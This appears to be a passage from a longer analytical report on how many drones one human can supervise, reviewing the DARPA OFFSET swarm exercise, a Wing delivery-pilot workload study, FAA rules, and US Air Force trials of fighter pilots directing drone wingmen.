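The field study took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, during the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. The swarm had to find and secure a high-value target in a mock town. Printed markers represented building labels, civilians, enemies and explosives. Some markers had Bluetooth transmitters that could disable a vehicle if it came too close. A disabled drone flew back to the launch area, and a disabled ground robot drove to a "medic" that could revive it.

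The commander stood in a room with no view of the vehicles and wore a headset that showed the town as a model on a table. With two hand controllers, the commander could turn, enlarge and point at the model. Most orders were plays, which the programme called tactics. "Surveil" sent drones to read the markers on a building, and other plays sealed off an area or explored a building's interior. The commander could also order vehicles to go to a point, stop or return. "Nudge" moved a blocked vehicle a little so that it could plan a new path.

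For each play, the commander could name the vehicles, name a group or let the software choose nearby vehicles with the right equipment. Many of the orders came from a mission plan the team wrote beforehand, and the commander started each phase with a single signal.

On 16 November, when visitors came to watch, the commander had 91 real vehicles, and 74 of them set out at least once in the first 35 minutes. One order called for nearly 60 vehicles. Later in the shift, after the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. They were not all active at the same time, because the enemy markers disabled many soon after launch and the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Adams and colleagues describe more than 100 vehicles with tasks at once only on the next day, when the vehicles were simulated.

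Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* gives a figure of up to 250 vehicles at once. In the 2023 paper, 250 is the number of simulated vehicles the system supported over the whole programme. The "100" in the paper's title is therefore a fair count of the vehicles one person used during a shift, but it doesn't mean that 100 real vehicles were moving at once.

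### Short bursts of overload

Of 12,181 usable workload scores, 377 (3.1%, although the paper gives 3.2%) were in the overload range. At five seconds per score, those scores cover about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. Yet Adams and colleagues write that the commanders crossed the overload threshold "frequently".

Both statements are correct, because the overload came in many short bursts spread over eight of the 12 shifts. During the 35 minutes the visitors watched, 16% of the scores were in the overload range, nearly six minutes in total. The longest burst in that period lasted just over two minutes, and the longest in any shift lasted four and a quarter. A small ground robot can usually stop and wait that long. A jet drone flying at 250 metres per second would cover 30 kilometres in two minutes, so the same burst could matter far more to a fighter pilot.

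The size of the swarm doesn't explain when the overload occurred:

| Shift | Vehicles available | Scores in the overload range |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 p.m. | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | 93 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November, with visitors | 91 real, later also 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, midday | 30 to 125 simulated, then 81 real and 30 simulated | 6.1% |
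| 18 November, afternoon, two commanders | 140 real and 50 simulated | 0% |

The highest share came from a one-hour session in a hotel conference room with only 26 simulated vehicles. The microphone was missing that day, so the session's scores are less reliable than most. The longest burst happened on 17 November, after the radio network had failed. The commander then had only 30 simulated vehicles but was struggling to get orders through to them.

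The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes. Their ratings averaged 33 out of 100, while the sensor scores averaged 47. Ratings this infrequent can easily miss a two-minute burst of overload. On 17 November, one rating was due during a burst, but the commander was too distracted to give it.

### Choosing vehicles one by one

In interviews after the exercise, both commanders said that picking individual vehicles for a play added to their workload. One described feeling "red lined" when the software's unreliable choices meant doing this continuously. At one point the software assigned real and simulated drones to the same plays, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area. Placing a waypoint within two feet of a marker was also slow. Starting a phase of the mission plan was stressful but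 took little effort.

These are the recollections of two people, but the sensor scores also tended to rise while a commander was preparing new orders. The RoboFlag players also reported more workload when they could give only waypoints. The field exercise also showed a risk if the software fails. A commander who can no longer trust it to choose vehicles has to go back to detailed control, which is a great deal of work with dozens of vehicles.

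Communication problems had a similar effect. When reports from the vehicles arrived at least half a minute late, the commander kept giving orders without knowing where the vehicles were. "We were flying blind," one said. Both also found it distracting when colleagues asked for information or gave them new tasks.

In the last shift, the two commanders divided the town between them. One said this reduced the workload, and the sensors, which measured only that commander, found no overload. The other, who ran the mission plan, reported a higher workload from discussing orders and working out whose vehicles were causing trouble near the boundary. Fighter pilots who share a group of drones might face the same problem.

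The single commander also had help from a colleague who decided which plays to call, and from others who replaced batteries, revived disabled drones and watched for danger. Both commanders had joined the project in 2017 and helped develop the system. Adams and colleagues say that the commanders completed their missions successfully, but the researchers measured workload, stress and fatigue, not how much of each mission the swarm achieved.

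The markers also made the work easier because the vehicles' cameras could read them reliably, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred picture showed a missile launcher or a lorry. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more recognition errors might increase the commander's workload.

### Delivery pilots with about 30 drones, then 76

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested six pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company. The pilots had supervised drones for about three years on average. The simulated drones took orders, flew their routes and landed without help. The pilot watched a map of crewed aircraft, a display of the delivery drones and a weather report, and had to pause all new departures if conditions became unsafe. In real operations a pilot can also order drones to land immediately, but the experiment did not include that option.

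Each pilot did two one-hour sessions on the same day. Every session had three routine ten-minute periods, one period in which a crewed aircraft came near, one in which two did, and one in which the weather turned bad. In the first session, three pilots supervised drones at ten launch sites and the other three supervised drones at 24. In the second, all six supervised drones at 24 sites.

| Average result | First session, 10 sites | First session, 24 sites | Second session, 24 sites |
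|---|---|---|---|
| Drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload score from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own workload rating, out of 100 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 93% | 93% | 96% |

The researchers aimed for 80 to 100 drones in the second session. They averaged 90 in the first week but only 62 in the second, and couldn't find out why.

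Overall workload did not differ significantly between the smaller and larger fleets, and the average scores never came near 60. Adams and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that they "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance.

### Practice may have hidden an increase

Every pilot supervised the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice, and practice seems to have mattered a great deal. During the first session, the average score fell from the first routine period to the third by 6.4 points for pilots with ten sites and by 9.7 points for those with 24. Many pilots said the beginning was harder because they didn't know what to expect.

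The increase that the researchers themselves had modelled was smaller than that. They assumed that people scan large groups of drones efficiently, so each added drone makes less extra work than the one before. In their model, workload *w* depends on the number of drones *n* as

*w* = *a*(1 + 0.5 ln *n*)

where *a* is the workload of monitoring one drone. With 29 drones, the workload is 2.7 times *a*, and with 76 it is 3.2 times *a*, an increase of 18%. On a measured score of about 29, that would be five points. An hour of practice could have cancelled it out completely.

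The scores from the third routine period are weak evidence that it did. By then, pilots in the first session had settled in, and their averages were 25.3 and 24.5. In the second session, with more than twice as many drones, the average was 27.7. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but it is in the direction the usual theory predicts. Giving half the pilots the larger fleet first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of fleet size.

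The model also predicted average workloads of 78 and 92, far into the overload range, when the sensor-based estimates were about 29. Adams and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the model. They may be right, but the sensor software's scale was derived from other IMPRINT models. Because two methods with a common origin differ by a factor of about three, a score below 60 is weak evidence that a pilot has capacity to spare.

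### What six pilots can and can't show

Six pilots are also too few to rule out a modest effect, even with many measurements from each. If five of them had worked harder with the larger fleet, a simple count couldn't have distinguished this from chance, since at least five of six pilots would fall on the same side 22% of the time by chance. Adams and colleagues calculated beforehand that they had an 89% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but this was for an interaction between conditions, not for the plain difference between fleets.

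A result that isn't statistically significant means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may also be compatible with a difference that matters. To show that the number of drones has no important effect, the researchers would need to state how large an increase would be important and show that their data exclude one that large.

They found an increase only when two crewed aircraft came near. Workload was then slightly but significantly higher with the larger fleet, mostly in the later minutes. Even this increase is hard to interpret, because the two crewed aircraft were far apart in the sessions with the larger fleet. In the sessions with the smaller fleet, they were close enough together for a pilot to watch both at once.

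The other measures were unlikely to reveal a problem. The pilots rated seven kinds of workload from one to seven, and the researchers expressed the total as a percentage of the maximum, 49. The lowest possible score was therefore about 14, so the average of 18.4 with the larger fleet was close to the minimum.

The questions about the situation were easy. In each session, a pilot could get at least 14 of the 18 right by naming any aircraft on the map and otherwise answering "no". None of the questions covered what the pilot's own drones were doing.

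Wing provided the pilots and the simulator, and it has a commercial interest in rules that let one pilot supervise more drones. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is another reason for an independent group to repeat them.

### Why more drones made so little extra work

The eye-tracking data suggest a simpler explanation for the result. Pilots spent a smaller share of the recorded viewing time on the display of their own drones when they had more than twice as many of them, 18% compared with 21% for the smaller fleets. They spent 60% of the time on the map of crewed aircraft with the larger fleet, up from 54% with the smaller ones.

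The pilots could supervise dozens of drones because their job was mainly to watch other air traffic and the weather, and they could pause departures for the whole fleet with one order. The number of planned events was the same for every fleet, and none of the events was a drone failure. The deliveries were also independent, so a pilot could direct one drone without knowing where the others were.

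In the earlier attention budget, a pilot had a fixed amount of work for the group plus some exceptions for each drone. In this study, the exceptions for each drone were close to zero, so it is good evidence against measuring workload by the number of drones alone. It doesn't refute the theory that workload grows when each drone requires its own decisions.

The pilots' responses to a weather warning were more worrying. The warning was a change in a few lines of text in the corner of a screen. In the first session, four of the six pilots gave a wrong answer more than two minutes after the change, and three were wrong again after nearly six minutes. The researchers think pilots who were slow to pause deliveries had probably not noticed the new report. Pilots did better in the second session, when they knew what to look for.

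Overload can't explain these failures, because the workload scores were low. One of the averages in the third routine period, 24.5, would have counted as underload by the field study's threshold. A delivery pilot on a quiet shift may be more likely to miss something because too little is happening than because there are too many drones. An alarm for weather changes would probably help more than a smaller fleet.

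Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to vary factors they expected to matter more, such as area size, drone density and terrain variation. Drone faults would also be worth adding, especially those that become more frequent as the fleet grows.

### Independent deliveries and coordinated teams

Adams also worked on A26, an earlier project by ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The project made the same distinction between drones that work independently and drones that depend on each other. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) calls the independent work "loosely coupled" and the interdependent work "tightly coupled".

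For the first kind, the project considered one person in an air-conditioned room supervising up to 100 delivery drones. For the second, it considered up to 11 drones of different types lighting fires along a ridge in difficult terrain as part of a wildfire response. These numbers describe the cases the researchers chose to study and are not safe limits. They do reflect the expectation that one person would supervise far fewer drones when the drones have to coordinate.

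Autonomous wingmen depend closely on one another. If the one jamming a radar turns back, the others may have to abandon their attack, whereas a delivery drone that turns back delays only one customer's order. A pilot supervising wingmen therefore has to understand how each one's situation affects the rest, which none of the delivery pilots had to do.

A26 also reviewed about 100 earlier papers on people supervising several vehicles. The groups ranged from two to 20 vehicles, and most of the experiments used simulations that didn't model aircraft realistically. Few measured safety directly, for example by counting collisions or lost drones. The review found no field studies with missions like those companies were planning. The two later studies by Adams's group fill part of this gap. One used real vehicles and the other used working delivery pilots, but neither used both.

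For the delivery case, the project listed 38 unexpected events and ten kinds of distraction. The Wing study later tested only nearby aircraft and bad weather. The project had also planned to test people in a simulator, but the FAA and the researchers dropped that part in 2021 and expanded the computer modelling instead. ASSURE concludes that researchers must answer more questions before the FAA can write substantial rules for one person supervising several drones.

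### What US civil rules allow

The FAA's current rules for small commercial drones (Part 107) prohibit one person from operating several at once without a waiver. Most commercial drones also need an individual waiver to fly out of the operator's sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules to make flights beyond the operator's sight routine. The final version has been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and must by law be issued by 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). As of 3 December, the FAA had not issued it.

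Under the proposal, companies with riskier operations would need an operating certificate, and fleet size would be one factor in that risk. FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* says these companies would have to appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and a flight coordinator. The coordinator would oversee the flights and intervene if necessary, and neither person would need a pilot's certificate, according to Railway Age's *FAA, TSA Eye 'Beyond Visual Line of Sight' Drone Operations Rule*.

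The coordinator's job would resemble what Wing's pilots did in the experiment. But these rules are for civil drones and don't determine how many wingmen an air force may give a fighter pilot.

### What a fighter pilot has to do as well

Unlike a fighter pilot, the OFFSET commanders and the delivery pilots had no aircraft of their own to fly. While flying, a fighter pilot can't wear a headset that blocks the view outside or stand in a room with colleagues who suggest which play to call.

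A delivery pilot who is unsure can pause departures, and the drones already in the air finish their trips and land. A commander in combat has no equally safe order, because wingmen that stop attacking still have to avoid missiles, and the enemy may use the pause to attack. The OFFSET vehicles faced a simulated enemy, but nobody was attacking the commander.

Losing track of a few vehicles also matters less in a large swarm. The OFFSET vehicles cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, and most could do the same jobs. A commander who forgot about five of 91 vehicles could still use 95% of the swarm. A fighter pilot who forgets one of four wingmen may lose the use of the team's only jammer, so the pilot has to know more about each aircraft than the swarm commander did.

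Fighter pilots could match these operators' training more easily than their other advantages. The OFFSET commanders used their interface for three to eight hours a week and knew from experience when they could safely accept the software's choices. Fighter pilots would need similar practice with their wingmen's software, on top of their existing training in flying and fighting.

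## Flight trials of combat drones and what officers report

Since October 2025, the US Air Force and its suppliers have announced several trials in which a fighter pilot directed a drone from the cockpit. The drone was usually an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet that General Atomics has used for more than five years as a stand-in for a CCA. The latest trial used a YFQ-44A, the prototype of Anduril's FQ-44.

| Date | Pilot's aircraft | Drone | Orders |
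|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | F-22, flying | One MQ-20 | Carry out a set mission |
| 13 February 2026 | F-22, flying | One MQ-20 | Manoeuvre, change waypoints, patrol, engage simulated threats |
| Spring 2026 | F-35, on the ground | One MQ-20 | Manoeuvre, change waypoints, report the positions of other aircraft |
| Early October 2026 | F-22, flying | One YFQ-44A | "High-level tactical directives" |

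Each pilot had a single drone, and none of the announcements includes a measurement of the pilot's workload.

### One pilot and one drone

The October 2025 flight took place over an Air Force test range in Nevada. According to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025), General Atomics paid for it from its own research budget while competing for the contract to produce the first CCAs. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-22, said its Skunk Works division had "led and orchestrated" the flight. The pilot used a tablet to make the drone carry out what Lockheed Martin (2025) calls "a specific mission profile". If the companies had prepared that profile beforehand, the pilot may have had little to decide.

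In February 2026, General Atomics and the Air Force gave an F-22 pilot a wider choice of orders for an MQ-20 drone at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilot could tell it to manoeuvre, change waypoints, fly a combat air patrol (guarding an area of sky) or engage an airborne threat, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026). The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) notes that the engagements were simulated.

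This time the tablet ran Bashi, made by Autonodyne (2026), a Boston company with an Air Force contract to develop the interface. The October flight used Lockheed Martin's own interface, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. Without workload measurements, the two flights can't show which interface made the pilot's job easier.

In June 2026, Autonodyne (2026) announced that an F-35 pilot had used Bashi to command an MQ-20 drone during a flight of three and a half hours. The Air Force, the F-35 programme office, General Atomics and Lockheed Martin also took part. The F-35 was on the ground when its pilot sent the orders, which reached the drone through satellites in low orbit (General Atomics, 2026). The trial showed that the radios and software worked together over a long distance, but because the pilot was not flying while giving orders,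 it provides no more evidence about workload in flight than a desk experiment would.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, US Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming with MQ-20 Avenger* calls the orders in this kind of teaming "intent-based tasking". Its examples include moving to a waypoint and starting a coordinated manoeuvre, which are more detailed than orders given under command by intent. The February order to fly a patrol comes closer because it leaves more of the flying to the software.

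*F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that crewed fighters flew alongside both CCA designs in the summer of 2026 without controlling them. In early October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives", and the drone's software carried them out as manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. According to *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* (曾, 2026), the units involved included the 412th Test Wing at Edwards and the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCAs. The Air Force's description gives no example of a directive, so it is hard to tell whether the pilot stated a goal, called something like a play or picked a manoeuvre from a menu.

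A month later, more than one CCA flew in formation for the first time. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software flew the drones and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Drones that coordinate among themselves could save a pilot a lot of work, but finding out how much would require measuring the pilot's workload.

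### Trials with more than one drone

At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones at once in an air combat training scenario. Hodges, in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, writes that the flight reduced pilot workload and improved situation awareness, but gives no figures and doesn't say what the flight was compared with. The pilots may have had less work than they would have had flying the same mission without drones, or only less than they would have had using older drone controls.

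Lockheed Martin's *Autonomous Technology in Uncrewed Systems* similarly concludes from a test with the University of Iowa that autonomy "can cut pilot workload". A person in another aircraft used a tablet to command two jets standing in for CCAs, which flew a patrol, engaged virtual threats and returned to base under autonomous control. The claim is plausible, but again the page includes no measurement to support it.

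Raytheon reported the largest number of drones under one pilot. In 2022, Steve Fino, a former F-15 pilot who led the company's work on autonomy, told TWZ that one pilot had been "essentially controlling four UAVs" in a mission relevant to combat. The programme used Firebee drones and a tablet. Fino would not name the customer and gave no results, so it is unclear how well the pilot managed the four drones or how much attention was left for flying.

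### Who decides when a drone fires

In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The target was digital, so the test didn't require anyone to identify a real enemy aircraft.

The U.S. Air Force says in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously and that the decision to release a weapon remains "exclusively with a human operator". General Dale White says in the same announcement that the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a human decides that the drone should fire and software then performs the steps.

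They leave open how specific the human decision has to be. A pilot might approve each shot at each target, or might approve in advance any target that meets certain conditions and let the drone choose when to fire. Approving each shot takes more attention, especially if several drones request approval at once. Approving targets in advance requires the pilot to foresee which aircraft might meet the conditions by mistake. The Air Force's general promise of human control rules out a drone firing on its own authority, but it doesn't specify how much the pilot must see or how long the pilot has to decide. The French aircrew had ten seconds to judge each of the drones' statements and did no better than guessing.

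### A general's warning about data

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey is the military deputy in the Air Force office that buys aircraft and oversees research and testing. At a training and simulation conference on 1 December 2026, he said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming military operators in general. Trevithick quotes him as warning of a future problem with CCAs, that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected".

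Cropsey wants pilots to face "a relatively simple set of decisions", even though the information behind them will come from many sensors. Choosing where to point, what to shoot and where to go should be largely intuitive. He compared this to using a phone, which is complex inside but responds to a touch.

Cropsey's testimony is informed, because someone in his job hears from the people who run the trials and may have seen results that the Air Force hasn't published. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in his own service's plans, although the warning supports the argument he made in the same appearance for more experiments in simulators. His remarks are good evidence that a senior official considers the problem unsolved. They don't show how many drones would be too many, because he gave no number of drones, error rate or workload score.

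The comparison with a phone is also limited, because people using a phone usually know what they want and can try again if they press the wrong thing. A pilot who sees only a recommendation to attack depends on the software that sorted the data. If the software discarded the one sensor reading that showed the target was a decoy, the decision would be simple but wrong. The pilot therefore needs a way to check the data behind the recommendation, and enough time to do it.

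### Tablet or built-in controls

Manufacturers began with tablets because they are quick to install. Raytheon's engineers told TWZ that handing a pilot a tablet was easier than changing a fighter's avionics software. Autonodyne says its tablet software has also worked with F-22s, F-16s and the parked F-35. This would have been slow to arrange if each aircraft had needed its own built-in controls.

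The main objection to tablets is that they give the pilot one more thing to look at. Michael Atwood, a vice-president of General Atomics, recalled that when flying with one "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons and think about a drone somewhere else. This is one person's recollection, but his company demonstrates drones with tablets, and his account agrees with the F-18 simulator experiment, in which aviators flew less accurately while using one. John Clark, who then headed Skunk Works, said in 2024 that touch controls might be the fastest way to begin experiments but "may not be the end state", according to TWZ's *F-35 AI-Enabled Drone Controller Capability Successfully Demonstrated*.

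Controls built into the cockpit would let the pilot use displays already in view. The F-35 has a wide touchscreen that could show the drones, and BAE Systems has proposed a helmet display intended to turn fighter pilots into "one-person command centers" (Sampson, 2026, *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*). Fino also suggested voice commands, since pilots already speak to human wingmen in a fixed vocabulary from a tactics manual. But an excited pilot may use the wrong words, and the radio may be poor.

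The main argument against built-in controls is that engineers have to change and test the software of each type of fighter. The F-22, which will be the first to control CCAs, also lacks the F-35's large touchscreen. The Air Force is adding a computer module to the F-22 that can run outside software, which may make integration easier. A drone display inside the helmet or on the main screen competes with the information the pilot needs to fly and fight. Built-in controls also don't change how many orders the pilot has to give.

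### A second person or more independent drones

Another crew member could take over the drones. In 2024, a "battle manager" in the back seat of an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to send two AI-controlled L-29 jets against simulated enemy fighters. It was the third test in a series and the first in which a human supervised the AI in real time, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024). Because someone else flies the L-39, the battle manager can give the drones far more attention than a pilot could. Andrews's computer model also supports this arrangement, since most of the workload it predicted came from flying and fighting.

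But the F-22 and F-35 have only one seat. A battle manager in a separate aircraft would need a secure link to the drones and a safe place to fly, and would have to find out what the fighter pilots wanted. Secure links are already a problem because the F-22 and F-35 use different directional datalinks, which are hard for an enemy to detect but can't communicate directly with each other. The common alternative, Link 16, would make the aircraft easier to find, as TWZ explains.

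Lockheed Martin has argued that the drones should do most of the work. In 2022, John Clark said that giving pilots "direct control of a bunch of uncrewed vehicles" was "really not a tenable path" because pilots already had a heavy workload, according to TWZ's *Vision For Future Manned-Unmanned Air Combat Laid Out By Skunk Works*. The company had explored a drone that used its sensors to watch the crewed aircraft and adjusted its own behaviour, so the pilot had to react less often.

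Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works Sees Value in MUM-T, Autonomous Aircraft* reports that Clark preferred "detached" drones, which work independently, to "attached" ones, which depend on the crewed aircraft for direction. One reason was tactical, since drones that fly close to a stealthy fighter but are easier to see on radar can show the enemy where to look.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, raised the main objection in 2024 when he said that armed drones must be under "tight control", which should include reliable line-of-sight communications. A drone that lost its link would normally fly home and leave the fight. Under such a rule, even very capable software can't replace the human once contact is lost.

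Greater independence can also make the drones harder to predict. A proposal in Air & Space Forces Magazine describes five levels of autonomy. At the highest level, the pilot gives the drones a mission, and the software may choose the order of tasks or leave some out. Their behaviour is "logical, but not always predictable". Under the proposal, a human must still consent to any use of weapons, so even the most independent drone would sometimes need the pilot's attention.

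These arrangements can be combined. Lockheed Martin, for example, argues for autonomy and also promotes a tablet that it says can control several drones. The choice between a tablet and a built-in display mainly affects where the pilot looks, while a second person or better autonomy can reduce the pilot's work. A single-seat fighter has no second person, so its pilot will probably need drones that require few orders, whichever screen the Air Force picks. The pilot would then have to trust decisions the drones make out of sight.

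### Why one drone doesn't stand for four

The trials mainly tested whether the equipment worked together. After the F-35 trial, Autonodyne said that the Air Force had validated the "initial system integration" and was turning to more flights, tactics and the actual CCA prototypes. This order is sensible because the radios must work with one drone before researchers can study a pilot directing four.

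A pilot who succeeds with one drone may still fail with four. In the earlier attention budget, the pilot had enough attention to control two drones directly, but not three.

Several causes of workload are also absent when there is only one drone. The pilot can't confuse it with another, doesn't have to choose which to help first, and doesn't have to keep drones out of each other's way. Command by intent helps less too, because the software has no work to divide among drones and no replacement to send.

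Combat adds work that these trials left out or only simulated. An enemy may jam the link, damage a drone and fire at the fighter within the same minute. The companies also choose which flights to announce. General Atomics praised the "flawless execution" of the February mission, but one success doesn't show how often orders fail or how much effort the pilot needs to recover when they do.

In an exercise at Edwards with the YFQ-44A, airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, controlled the prototypes on every flight, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The exercise dealt with procedures for deploying and maintaining the drones, and the published account includes no workload results. A useful trial would have the same fighter pilots fly the same mission with one, two and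 four drones, with a few planned failures, and record their flying, awareness and workload each time. The Air Force may already have such data, since it treats the workable number of drones per pilot as classified.
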